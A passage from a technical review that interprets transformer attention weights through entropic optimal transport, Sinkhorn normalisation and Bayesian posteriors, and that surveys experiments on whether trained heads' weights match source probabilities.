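Optimal transport seeks the way to move mass from one set of places to another at the least total cost. If each query has one unit of mass to distribute among the keys, a matrix of attention weights is a transport plan. The softmax weights are the best plan when the cost of sending a unit of mass to a key is minus the key's score and the objective also rewards spreading the mass out. This derivation makes no assumption about how queries arise, so it gives less reason than the mixture model to expect calibrated weights. But it shows that what the weights can mean depends on two choices, how large to make the reward for spreading and whether to limit how much weight a key can receive.

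### Moving mass at least cost

Suppose that origin $i$ holds a mass $a_i$, destination $j$ needs a mass $b_j$, and moving one unit from $i$ to $j$ costs $C_{ij}$. A transport plan $P$ lists the mass $P_{ij}$ that travels along each route. Each row of $P$ must sum to $a_i$, so that all the mass leaves, and each column must sum to $b_j$, so that every destination gets what it needs. The classical problem is to find the plan with the lowest total cost, and its solutions tend to leave most routes empty. Entropic optimal transport adds a reward for entropy, with a strength $\varepsilon$:

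$$\min_P\;\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}-\varepsilon H(P),\qquad H(P)=-\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\ln P_{ij}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the solution is close to a classical optimal transport plan. When $\varepsilon$ is very large, the costs hardly matter, and every origin divides its mass among the destinations in proportion to the amount each must receive.

### One query and no limit on the keys

Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, takes a single query with one unit of mass and drops the column constraint. The problem is then to choose non-negative weights $p_j$ that sum to one and minimise

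$$J(p)=-\sum_j p_j s_j+\varepsilon\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$$

Litman proves that if $\varepsilon$ equals the temperature $\tau$, the attention weights are the only solution. The proof has three steps:

1. A minimum exists because $J$ is continuous and the set of possible weights is closed and bounded. It is unique because $J$ is strictly convex: the second derivative of $x\ln x$ is $1/x$, which is positive.
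2. Every weight at the minimum is positive. The slope of $x\ln x$ tends to minus infinity as $x$ approaches zero, so moving a little mass onto an empty key always lowers $J$.
3. The only remaining constraint is that the weights sum to one. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for this constraint, the derivative with respect to each weight must satisfy $-s_j+\tau(\ln p_j+1)-\lambda=0$. Solving for $p_j$ gives $\exp(s_j/\tau)$ times a factor that is the same for every key, and the sum constraint turns that factor into the softmax denominator.

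There is also a shorter route. Write $\alpha$ for the softmax weights and $Z$ for the softmax denominator. Substituting $s_j=\tau\ln\alpha_j+\tau\ln Z$ into $J$ gives

$$J(p)=-\tau\ln Z+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\alpha),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\alpha)=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{\alpha_j}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when $p=\alpha$ and positive otherwise. For the scores 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, putting all the weight on the first key gives $J=-2$ and equal weights give $-2.099$. The softmax weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give the minimum, $-\ln 11.107=-2.408$.

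### What the transport language adds

Litman calls this case "degenerate", since it has one origin and no requirement at the destinations. With many queries, the problem splits into a separate problem for each query, because no constraint links the rows. Litman describes the link between softmax and entropy as a classic result from statistical mechanics, where the softmax is called the Gibbs distribution. Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, derive the same weights without using transport. They start from a lookup that returns only the value of the highest-scoring key, and smooth it by adding the entropy term.

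By a classic result, softmax weights have the highest entropy of any weights with the same expected score. In the example, the expected score is 1.575 and the entropy is 0.832. The weights 0.575, 0.425 and 0 have the same expected score but an entropy of only 0.682. The softmax is therefore the least committed choice for someone who knows only that the score of the source averages 1.575. But this average comes from the head's own scores and temperature, not from observed sources. Temperature scaling sets the expected score from data, using true labels that an ordinary head doesn't have. At the temperature with the lowest NLL, the expected score, averaged over the examples, equals the average score of the true labels.

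Two other results give the weights a probabilistic meaning, though neither is about the source. Niculae and colleagues note that the softmax can come from random noise. If we add independent standard Gumbel noise to the scores 2, 1 and 0 and pick the highest total, the first key comes out highest in 66.5% of draws. This frequency is exact, but it describes the added noise. Litman derives the gradient formula from the previous section and shows that it matches an update rule from reinforcement learning, in which the weight on a key is the probability of choosing it. Such probabilities need not match any frequency in the world, since a policy that always picks the slightly better of two options is a good one.

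The transport view adds a way to derive different attention layers by changing the problem. One can replace the entropy with another term, which leads back to Bayes' rule, or restore the column constraint.

### Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem

Suppose that we penalise divergence from a prior $\pi$ instead of rewarding entropy:

$$\min_p\;\sum_j p_jC_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p_j\propto\pi_j\exp(-C_j/\varepsilon)$$

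Litman calls the version with $C_j=-s_j$ PriorSoftmax. It reduces to standard attention when the prior is uniform, because the divergence then equals $\ln n$ minus the entropy.

If the cost is minus the log-likelihood, $C_j=-\ln L_j$, and the strength is 1, the solution is Bayes' posterior, because $\exp(-C_j)$ is the likelihood. The objective then equals $-\ln\sum_j\pi_jL_j$ plus the KL divergence from $p$ to the posterior. This variational form of Bayes' rule is the basis of variational inference, which minimises the same objective over a simpler family of distributions when the posterior is intractable. Here the minimisation is over all possible weights, so it gives the exact posterior.

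Any other strength gives a tempered posterior, proportional to $\pi_jL_j^{1/\varepsilon}$. In Chedid's example from the previous section, two sources have prior probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.2. The weight on the less common source depends heavily on the strength:

| Strength $\varepsilon$ | Weight on the source with prior 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Very large | 0.100 (the prior) |
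| 2 | 0.136 |
| 1 | 0.182 (Bayes' posterior) |
| 0.5 | 0.308 |
| Close to 0 | 1.000 |

A strength of 0.5 squares the likelihoods, which counts the same evidence twice. If the prior and likelihoods are right, a head with this strength would give a weight of 0.308 to a position that is the source 18.2% of the time.

Only the ratio $C_j/\varepsilon$ matters, so setting $\varepsilon = 1$ assumes that the cost is already in units of log-likelihood. If the cost is half the squared distance between query and key, the right $\varepsilon$ under Gaussian noise is the noise variance. Standard attention instead sets $\varepsilon = \sqrt{d_k}$. Litman describes this as a "principled heuristic" for adapting the entropy reward to the size of the keys, but the choice does not depend on how often a position turns out to be the source.

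Litman also gives PriorSoftmax a Bayesian interpretation, in which $\exp(s_j/\tau)$ is the likelihood and standard attention has a uniform prior. With Gaussian noise, the prior is uniform only if the keys have equal length. Otherwise it depends on key length, as described in the previous section.

This interpretation is more informative for ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases), which lowers a key's score in proportion to its distance from the query. Litman shows that subtracting $\gamma|i-j|$ from the score is equivalent to using a prior proportional to $\exp(-\gamma|i-j|/\tau)$. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\tau=1$, each extra step of distance cuts the prior probability by 39%. If the sources are labelled, one could check this prior by counting how often the source lies at each distance.

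### Weights of exactly zero

Replacing the entropy with a different reward can give weights that are not a posterior at all. Sparsemax penalises half the sum of the squared weights, so at temperature 1 its solution is

$$p_j=\max(0,\;s_j-\theta)$$

where the threshold $\theta$ makes the weights sum to one. Keys that score below the threshold get exactly zero. The entmax family has a parameter, usually called $\alpha$, that interpolates between softmax ($\alpha=1$) and sparsemax ($\alpha=2$) and continues beyond it. For the example scores, the weights are:

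| | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Entmax with $\alpha=1.5$ | 0.831 | 0.169 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Niculae and colleagues point out that softmax weights are never exactly zero when the scores are finite. Posteriors from Bayes' rule are also never zero if all the priors and likelihoods are positive, as they are with Gaussian noise. A posterior of zero therefore requires a prior or likelihood of zero, which means the model rules the position out completely. That is a strong claim about a key that scored one point less than the best. If a position with zero weight turns out to be the source even once, the NLL is infinite.

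A mixture model like the one in the previous section, with positive priors, cannot produce sparsemax's zeros, even if its noise distribution makes some queries impossible for some keys. In such a model, the likelihood of a key depends only on that key and the query. If it is zero, the key gets no weight whatever the other keys are, as long as one of them is possible. Under sparsemax, whether a key gets zero weight also depends on the other keys' scores. A key with score 0 gets no weight next to keys with scores 2 and 1, but gets 0.25 when the only other key scores 0.5.

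### Sinkhorn's algorithm and the column constraint

Restoring the column constraint makes the queries compete for the keys, which changes the weights in a different way. Attention is doubly stochastic if every row and every column of the weight matrix sums to one. Suppose that, at temperature 1, query 1 has scores of 2 and 0 with keys 1 and 2, and query 2 has scores of 1 and 0. Softmax gives key 1 a weight of 0.881 from query 1 and 0.731 from query 2, so the column for key 1 sums to 1.612 and the column for key 2 sums to only 0.388.

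Sinkhorn's algorithm starts from the exponentials of the scores and alternates two steps: divide each row by its sum, then divide each column by its sum. The first step is the softmax. The weights on key 1 then change as follows:

| Step | Query 1 | Query 2 | Total on key 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rows (softmax) | 0.881 | 0.731 | 1.612 |
| 2. Columns | 0.546 | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| 3. Rows | 0.640 | 0.396 | 1.036 |
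| 4. Columns | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.000 |
| 5. Rows | 0.624 | 0.379 | 1.002 |
| Limit | 0.622 | 0.378 | 1.000 |

The limit solves the entropic transport problem in which every query sends one unit and every key receives one. The Lagrange multipliers for the columns add a factor for each key, so the solution has the form $u_i\exp(s_{ij}/\varepsilon)v_j$, and the algorithm finds $u_i$ and $v_j$. We can check the solution by hand with two queries and two keys. Rescaling rows and columns does not change the ratio $P_{11}P_{22}/(P_{12}P_{21})$, which here is $e^{2+0-0-1}=e$. A doubly stochastic $2\times2$ matrix has $P_{11}=P_{22}$ and $P_{12}=P_{21}$, so $P_{11}/P_{12}=\sqrt{e}$ and $P_{11}=0.622$.

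The weight of query 2 on key 1 has fallen from 0.731 to 0.378, though neither its scores nor its keys have changed. It fell because query 1 fits key 1 better and the weights on each key must now sum to one. Whether 0.378 is the better probability depends on the data. If the queries are points in one photograph and the keys are points in another, two queries should not share a key. But if the queries are two pronouns that refer to the same noun, key 1, then key 1 is the source for both. Doubly stochastic weights can't reflect this, because the two queries' weights on key 1 always average 0.5.

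Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Sinkformers* that adding a constant to all the scores of one key leaves the doubly stochastic weights unchanged. If we add 10 to both scores for key 1, softmax gives that key more than 0.9999 of each query's weight, while Sinkhorn's algorithm still gives 0.622 and 0.378. They note that dot products and squared distances therefore give the same weights. This invariance removes the length penalty that complicated the mixture model, but also any real information that one key is more likely than another to be the source.

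Even if each key matches exactly one query, the posterior probability that query 2 belongs to key 1 is 0.269, not 0.378, assuming that the scores are log-likelihoods and the two possible matchings are equally likely beforehand. Pairing each query with the key of the same number gives a total score of 2, and swapping the pairs gives 1, so the matchings have posterior probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Niculae and colleagues explain that Sinkhorn's algorithm applies the entropy to the individual entries of the matrix rather than to the distribution over whole matchings, so its result lacks the maximum-entropy interpretation. Computing the exact probabilities is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, whereas Sinkhorn's algorithm is fast.

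Suppose there are $N$ copies of each query and each key is the source for exactly $N$ of the $2N$ copies. The share of query 2's copies that belong to key 1 is 0.269 when $N=1$ and approaches Sinkhorn's value of 0.378 as $N$ grows. Sinkhorn's weights are therefore exact in the limit of many queries with a fixed quota per key, but only approximate for a one-to-one matching.

### Transformers with doubly stochastic attention

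Sander and colleagues replaced the softmax in existing transformers with Sinkhorn's algorithm and called the result a Sinkformer. They used an odd number of steps, so that the rows still sum to one, and found that 3 to 5 steps were usually enough. They tried Sinkhorn's algorithm because, in three ordinary transformers trained on images of digits, German–English translation and 3D shapes, the sums of most columns of the softmax matrices moved towards one during training.

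This drift is weak evidence that the individual weights are right, because column sums near one show only that the keys receive similar total weight. A matrix with equal weights everywhere is doubly stochastic, and so is one in which every query puts all its weight on a different wrong key.

The Sinkformers were as accurate as ordinary transformers or somewhat better:

| Task | Measure | Softmax | Sinkhorn |
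|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes, Set Transformer | Median accuracy, 4 runs | 86.3% | 88.4% |
| 3D shapes, Point Cloud Transformer | Median accuracy, 4 runs | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| Cats and dogs, Vision Transformer | Median accuracy, 5 runs | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| German–English translation | Median BLEU score, 6 runs | 34.68 | 34.73 |

Only the gain for the Set Transformer is large, and its best run used 21 steps of Sinkhorn's algorithm. Putting the algorithm into a trained translation transformer, with no further training, lowered the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) only from 34.43 to 33.81, so the network's predictions evidently did not depend much on the exact attention weights.

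For translation, Sander and colleagues changed only the encoder, because a decoder's mask prevents direct use of the algorithm. The only doubly stochastic matrix possible under such a mask is the identity. The first token can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of one, which uses up the first column. The second token must then put all its weight on itself, and so on down the sequence. Standard language models have this mask, so exact double stochasticity would stop their tokens from exchanging information.

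Later work has mostly aimed at efficiency and at how signals pass through deep networks. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, describe several designs that avoid Sinkhorn's iterations, including ESPFormer (2025), which solves many one-dimensional transport problems, and a transformer that gets its doubly stochastic matrices from a quantum circuit (2025). They themselves study rank collapse, in which repeated averaging makes all token representations more and more alike. They multiplied attention matrices from different layers of trained transformers and measured how close the products came to this state. Averaged over the first 8 layers, Sinkhorn's algorithm preserved more variety than softmax in 98.6% of the sampled products for news articles, 78.8% for cats and dogs, and 65.5% for digits. The advantage disappeared when they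 used random matrices instead of trained ones. They also prove that, when the scores are small, a network of Sinkhorn attention layers without skip connections or feed-forward layers collapses doubly exponentially with depth, as earlier work had shown for softmax.

Lapenna and colleagues liken double stochasticity to a higher temperature, because both spread the weights more evenly. That would improve the calibration of an overconfident head but worsen that of an underconfident one, so the effect has to be measured. No study of doubly stochastic attention appears to have reported ECE or compared NLL on test data, so the calibration of these models' weights and final predictions is unknown. Sander and colleagues focused on accuracy and translation quality, and Lapenna and colleagues on rank.

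### Matching points between images

Calibration is easier to test when the task is to match points that show the same physical spot in two images of a scene. The column constraint then holds physically, since a point in one image has at most one match in the other, and the known camera positions provide labels. *SuperGlue* (Sarlin, DeTone and colleagues, 2019) is a network for this task that ends in an entropic transport problem. Nine layers of attention, within and between the images, produce a vector for each point. The score of a pair is the dot product of its vectors, and 100 steps of Sinkhorn's algorithm turn the scores into a matrix of match probabilities.

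Some points have no partner because they are hidden or the detector missed them. Sarlin and colleagues therefore added a "dustbin" to each image, with a single learned score, that can absorb any number of unmatched points. It serves as the "none of these" source that a standard softmax lacks. In the example with two queries and two keys, a dustbin with a score of 0 takes 0.489 of the weight of query 2, leaving 0.267 for key 1 and 0.244 for key 2. The earlier calculations used the same scores but gave 0.731, 0.378 and 0.269 for the probability that query 2 belongs to key 1.

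The constraint can be a design choice even in this field. *COG* (2026) estimates the position and orientation of an unfamiliar object from one reference view. Its network predicts how likely each point is to have a partner, and these predictions, rather than one unit of mass per point, set the row and column sums. Errors in the predicted sums would also distort the match weights.

SuperGlue's training loss is the NLL of the true matches, with points labelled as unmatched assigned to the dustbin, so each entry of its output matrix is a forecast with a label, like the output of a pointer network. The attention weights in its nine earlier layers have no labels. *LightGlue* (2023) also trains on labelled matches but averages the loss separately over matched and unmatched points to balance them. If unmatched points are rare, each one has more weight in the loss than a matched point. The probabilities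 that minimise a reweighted loss generally differ from the true frequencies, so such a model could be miscalibrated even with perfect training.

Sarlin and colleagues either keep only matches with a confidence above 0.2 or pass all matches, with their confidences, to the next stage. If the confidences were calibrated, about four in five matches just above the threshold would be wrong, but nobody appears to have published a test of their calibration. Reports on related matchers suggest that these confidences may not be calibrated. According to Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), who propose a matcher that estimates its own uncertainty, wrong matches can still get high similarity scores when the viewpoint changes a lot or surfaces lack texture. *Deep Learning Reforms Image Matching* (2025), a survey, notes that the uncertainties matchers report are rarely calibrated across different kinds of images.

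The closest measurement is in *Semi-Dense Matching Uncertainty Is Not Just Local Confidence* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which studies matchers that first choose a coarse cell in the other image and then refine the position within a small window. These matchers use no transport layer. Their coarse confidence is a dual softmax, the product of a softmax over the rows and one over the columns, which would give 0.197 for query 2 and key 1. Existing uncertainty estimates cover only the refinement step, so they treat the choice of cell as certain.

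Hoang and colleagues replaced this estimate with a mixture of a narrow error distribution, for the right cell, and a wide one, for a wrong cell. The probability of a wrong cell depends on the coarse confidence and on how spread out the row softmax is. They fitted nine parameters on 200 image pairs and left the matcher unchanged. On other pairs from the same collection, results for one matcher were:

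| Error model | NLL | Gap between predicted and observed error |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement step only | 2.897 | 7.756 |
| Mixture, before fitting | 1.962 | 2.530 |
| Mixture, after fitting | 1.546 | 1.612 |

Most of the improvement came from allowing for the possibility that the cell was wrong. The refinement-only model could not predict an error larger than about 10 pixels, so it was badly overconfident about the worst mistakes.

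On a different collection of images, without refitting, the cell was right more often when its estimated probability of being right was higher, but the probabilities did not exactly equal the success rates. The estimate also uses how well each match fits the geometry of the whole scene, so this result doesn't test the softmax alone. In one comparison, Hoang and colleagues weighted each match by its raw coarse confidence when estimating the transformation between two images. This scored 49.0 on a measure that rewards errors below 3 pixels, compared with 43.9 for equal weights, 52.6 for a standard method that discards outliers and 60.5 for their fitted probabilities. A simple rule that reduces the weight of badly fitting matches, without using the matcher's confidence, scored 59.4. The raw confidences therefore contain some information about which matches to trust, but they were poor substitutes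 for probabilities.

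## What attention weights do in transformers that compute known posteriors

The mixture model and the transport problem show what attention weights would mean under certain assumptions, but not whether training produces weights with that meaning. To test this, researchers train small transformers on artificial tasks for which Bayes' rule gives the exact answer. The predictions often match the exact posterior very closely. Where researchers have examined the attention weights, the weights mostly select or average the information a prediction needs, rather than having the meaning either model gives them. The values and the feed-forward layers (which process each position separately) then turn that information into probabilities.

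### Tasks with an exact answer

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) introduces four tasks of this kind, called "Bayesian wind tunnels". In the first, each sequence uses a hidden random one-to-one code on 20 symbols. The transformer is given pairs of inputs and outputs from the code and must predict the output for the next input. Under Bayes' rule, every output already used is excluded and the others are equally likely. With four symbols, for example, the pairs 1→3 and 2→1 leave outputs 2 and 4 for any new input, with a probability of 0.5 each. With 20 symbols, the entropy of the exact answer falls from 4.32 bits at the start to 1 bit when two outputs remain.

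A transformer cannot do this by memorising codes, because there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ of them and 150,000 training steps with 64 fresh sequences each would cover at most 4 in a trillion. But the rule it has to learn is simple. The exact posterior is always uniform over the possibilities that remain, so the model only has to eliminate candidates and never has to weigh evidence.

The second task, tracking the state of a hidden Markov model, does require weighing evidence. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. For every sequence, Agarwal and colleagues drew new random tables of transition and emission probabilities for five states and five symbols. The transformer reads the tables in a header and then tracks the state from the symbols. The forward algorithm computes the exact posterior. For each symbol, it passes the current probabilities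 through the transition table, multiplies each state's probability by the probability that the state emits the observed symbol, and rescales the results to sum to one.

The other two tasks are recall, in which the model must return a cue's partner from a list of pairs, and linear regression with a Gaussian prior, where the unknown is continuous.

### Errors in bits

The main measure is the absolute difference between the entropies of the model's prediction and the exact posterior, averaged over all positions. On the code task, a transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new codes. On hidden Markov models, a similar-sized transformer had an error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 1.5 times that length and 0.029 bits at 2.5 times, with no sudden jump at the training length. This suggests that the network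 learned a step it can repeat.

A model can match the posterior's entropy without matching the posterior. In the four-symbol example, a model that gave a probability of 0.5 to each of the two excluded outputs would also have an entropy of 1 bit. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence from the exact posterior, which averaged 0.0008 nats for new inputs on the code task and 0.0001 nats on hidden Markov models. The hidden Markov model figure is inconsistent with the total variation distance of 0.018 reported beside it, since Pinsker's inequality limits the average distance to 0.0074 for a divergence that small. Either figure would mean that the predictions are close to exact. On regression the transformer's divergence was larger, at 0.034 nats.

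They ran the same tasks on three other kinds of network. A multilayer perceptron, which has fully connected layers but no attention or memory, received the whole preceding sequence as one input. An LSTM reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. Mamba also keeps a fixed-size state, but the current input controls how that state changes.

| Network | Code task, error in bits | Hidden Markov models, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
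|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance level |

The perceptron had the same training recipe as the transformer and a parameter count within 1% of it, but was over 200 times worse on the code task. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger design without attention could narrow the gap. The transformer's result on hidden Markov models also depends heavily on the set-up. It is 0.049 bits here and 0.000075 bits for the version tuned to the task, though both have about 2.7 million parameters. Mamba's lead in that column is therefore weak evidence that it is the better design.

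Mamba has no attention weights, yet it tracked the posterior over hidden states to within 0.024 bits, and its final-layer representations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. A network can therefore approximate a posterior well without attention weights, so accurate predictions from a transformer are not evidence that its attention weights are probabilities.

### Attention as routing

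Agarwal and colleagues then examined the keys, values and attention patterns of their transformers. In their account, the first layer sets up a separate direction for each input symbol, the middle layers narrow attention to the relevant positions, and the last layers refine the probabilities. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer mattered far more than any other.

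The evidence for separate directions is weaker than it looks. The keys in the first layer had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.052, compared with 0.082 for a random baseline. But independent random directions in 192 dimensions, the size of the model's vectors, would average about 0.058, so most of the keys' near-orthogonality would be expected by chance.

Two other results indicate that the probabilities are not in the weights. Agarwal and colleagues compared the code-task model after 100,000 and 150,000 training steps. The attention patterns hardly changed, but the error fell, mostly at late positions where few possible outputs remain. Over the same period, the heads' outputs for these nearly certain cases spread from a tight cluster into a smooth curve ordered by entropy. Agarwal and colleagues also trained linear probes to estimate the exact entropy from a layer's activations,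 and found that the feed-forward layers improved these estimates the most. They conclude that attention mainly determines where information goes.

Attention is still necessary, however. Switching it off in the top two layers left the error on hidden Markov models at only 0.0016 bits at the training length, but the error rose to 0.56 bits at 1.5 times that length and 1.79 bits at 2.5 times. With five possible outcomes, the entropy cannot exceed 2.32 bits, so an error of 1.79 bits is close to total failure.

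They also report that queries in deeper layers align with the keys of the answers that are still possible, which resembles Bayesian elimination. However, they show this with cosine similarities, which lack the scale needed to recover the attention weights, and they do not compare any weight with a posterior probability. Such a comparison would be hard to define on the code task, because a head can attend only to tokens in the context, and the outputs there are exactly the ones that Bayes' rule has excluded. In the four-symbol example, symbol 4 has a posterior probability of 0.5 but does not appear in the context, so no attention weight can represent that probability. To exclude 3 and 1, some head has to give weight to their positions, even though both symbols have zero probability.

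### Weights that ignore the evidence

Attention patterns can be nearly the same for contexts with very different posteriors. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on three-state hidden Markov models in which a parameter $x$ sets how readily the state changes. The trained weights depended almost entirely on the distance between tokens. Each further step away from a token multiplied its weight by about $1-3x$, which is 0.55 for $x=0.15$. Three tokens that all point to one state and three that contradict each other leave very different posteriors, but the head gives both sets nearly the same weights, so the entropy of the weights cannot track uncertainty about the state.

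The factor $1-3x$ is the rate at which the system forgets its past, so the weight on a token reflects how much its evidence still matters. What the token is evidence for is in the value vectors, which point towards the three corners of a triangle, one for each state. Piotrowski and colleagues could predict the weights, values and embeddings from an equation in which every token contributes a separate correction:

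$$\text{belief}=\pi+\sum_s\bigl[P(\text{state now}\mid \text{token } s)-\pi\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is the long-run distribution over the three states. The equation adds a correction for each token, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence. Suppose the state never changes, the three states are equally likely beforehand, and each of three tokens alone would raise the probability of state A to 0.6. Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.931, but adding the corrections gives $0.333+3\times0.267=1.133$, which is not a probability. In the trained networks, the feed-forward layer converts the sum into the correct posterior. The equation matched best when the symbols were moderately informative about the state.

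If $x$ is above 1/3, the factor $1-3x$ is negative, so a token's influence switches sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, and a single head performed worse than two. With two heads, one attended to even distances and the other to odd ones, and their value vectors pointed in opposite directions. Each head's weights then describe half of a sum of positive and negative contributions, and that sum can't be read as a probability distribution over sources.

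*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes a similar split in 45 trained transformers that infer a hidden cause from two observed tokens. The attention layer's output is close to a plain average of the two tokens, with nearly equal fitted coefficients between 0.54 and 0.57 in every context. The exact belief can take five values, but right after attention the networks distinguish only three: evidence for, evidence against, and disagreement between the tokens.

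### Belief propagation by construction

In these experiments, researchers examined networks they had trained. Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, instead wrote down the weights of a transformer that runs belief propagation. This algorithm computes probabilities in a network of linked true-or-false statements by repeatedly updating each statement's probability from those of its neighbours, and it is exact if the links form a tree.

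Each statement is one token, which holds its current belief, its own index and the indices of its neighbours. Attention heads find the neighbours by index and copy their beliefs, and the feed-forward layer combines them:

$$b=\frac{m_0m_1}{m_0m_1+(1-m_0)(1-m_1)}$$

If the neighbours have beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4, the new belief is $0.32/(0.32+0.12)=0.727$. If the first belief fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the new belief would fall to 0.222, but the attention weights would stay the same, because each head puts practically all its weight on its neighbour whatever that neighbour's belief. A weight near one here correctly indicates where to look, but it does not measure whether the neighbour's statement is true. Coppola likewise describes the attention softmax as a lookup table and places the inference in the feed-forward layer.

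Coppola's results differ in how much they imply about trained models:

1. Any transformer whose feed-forward layers use the sigmoid function runs a weighted form of belief propagation on some graph. Coppola proves this for all weights, trained or random, by defining the graph from the weights. The proof is therefore no more evidence of calibration than the mixture identity, which also holds for any head.
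2. Specific weights make the transformer run exact belief propagation, which gives exact posteriors on trees. This shows what the architecture can do.
3. A sigmoid transformer that gives exact posteriors for all inputs must have those weights.

The proof checker Lean verified all three. The evidence from training is a single experiment, in which a two-layer transformer with about 5,000 parameters learned to approximate the exact probabilities of two linked statements, with an average error of 0.00075 on 2,000 new examples. That network used a different activation function, ReLU, and Coppola acknowledges that its internal steps need not be those of belief propagation. The task also differs from the construction, because the answer depends on a table of four numbers that describes the link. The combining rule above would return 0.5 every time, since all beliefs start at 0.5. The experiment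 shows that gradient descent can find a network that outputs these posteriors, but not how the network computes them or what its attention weights are.

### A posterior over attention patterns

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, also derive a posterior, but over the attention pattern itself. They start from a network with random Gaussian weights, condition on training sequences, and compute the posterior probability of each possible attention matrix. The result describes which patterns training is likely to produce.

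A single head must output, at every position, the token just before it. With softmax attention and few training sequences, the most probable pattern spreads weight equally over the whole sequence. At about 300 sequences, it jumps to one concentrated on the preceding position. Linear attention first learns to attend equally to everything, then shifts gradually to copying the preceding token. Networks trained with a standard optimiser matched these predictions, as did networks sampled with Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient descent so that its results follow the posterior. The theory covers one layer and assumes very wide networks.

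The posterior probabilities over networks are different from the attention weights. In this task the source is always the preceding position, so a head that had learned the rule would give it a weight of 1. In sequences of 25 tokens, a head that has not yet learned the rule gives it 0.04. The weight is that low because the network has seen too little data to learn anything better, not because the preceding token has a 4% chance of being the source. A posterior probability of 0.9 for the copying pattern would mean that 90% of the plausible networks have that pattern, and each of those could put nearly all its weight on one position.

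### Comparing weights with the probability of each source

A direct test of calibration needs a task in which several positions could be the source and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each. The nearest thing to such a test compares a head's learned temperature with the correct one. In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) trained a single softmax head to remove noise from a query, given 500 clean tokens from the same distribution. They prove that if all clean tokens have the same norm, the output of a head whose softmax temperature equals the noise variance approaches the optimal estimate as the context grows. Its attention weights are then the mixture-model weights.

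In an experiment with eight clusters of tokens, the noise variance was 0.1, so the multiplier that matched the noise was 10. The trained head learned 5.13. Where a multiplier of 10 would favour one token over another by 9 to 1, the head favoured it by about 3 to 1 (0.76 against 0.24). The width of the clusters explains part of this gap, but the exact formula for the clusters still has a multiplier of 8.3. The head was therefore underconfident, although its error was close to the lowest possible.

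Another of their tasks shows why training does not correct this. The clean tokens lay in a random eight-dimensional subspace, and the noise variance was 1. The head learned a multiplier of 0.194 and compensated by scaling up its values by 1.6. A context token that scored one standard deviation above average got about 4 times the average token's weight, whereas a head whose multiplier matched the noise would have given it about 1,000 times the average weight. The output was still close to the exact posterior mean, because a head with widely spread weights acts almost like linear attention, where only the product of the multiplier and the value scale matters. A head can therefore have low prediction error even if its weights do not match the probabilities of the sources.

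*How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025) analyses noisy copying, in which a trigger word appears twice in a sentence, followed once by a generic word and once by an informative one. The next word is the generic one with probability $\alpha$ and the informative one otherwise, so a head whose attention weights matched the posterior would split them in the ratio $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer's loss can come arbitrarily close to the minimum, but its construction doesn't use such weights. The attention matrix has a negative term for the generic word, and a separate matrix supplies that word's score from the trigger alone. The construction also uses linear or ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one.

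*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) comes closest to a full test. In its sequences, each token depends on the token $k$ steps earlier, where the lag $k$ is unknown but fixed within a sequence. The lag determines which position is the source of the next token. Each lag's posterior probability follows from how well that lag explains the sequence so far. The optimal prediction averages over the lags using these probabilities, just as a head averages over positions using its attention weights.

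They constructed a three-layer transformer whose last layer does almost this. Its weights, however, come from a different formula. Bayes' rule adds up the log-likelihood of every token under each lag, so its evidence grows with the length of the sequence. The constructed weights are a softmax over the average, across tokens, of each lag's share of the likelihood, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. For example, suppose there are two possible lags and 20 tokens to judge them by. Two of the tokens have a probability of 0.9 under the first lag and 0.1 under the second, and the other 18 are equally likely under both. With $\beta=20$:

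| Tokens with the same mix of evidence | Posterior of the first lag | Constructed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.832 |
| 200 | More than 0.999999 | 0.832 |

A larger $\beta$ would give the right weight at 20 tokens but the wrong one at other lengths. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that in certain cases the construction approaches the most likely lag as the sequence grows. The construction also performed as well as transformers they trained from scratch, whose attention maps had similar patterns. However, they did not plot a trained head's weight on each lag against that lag's posterior probability.

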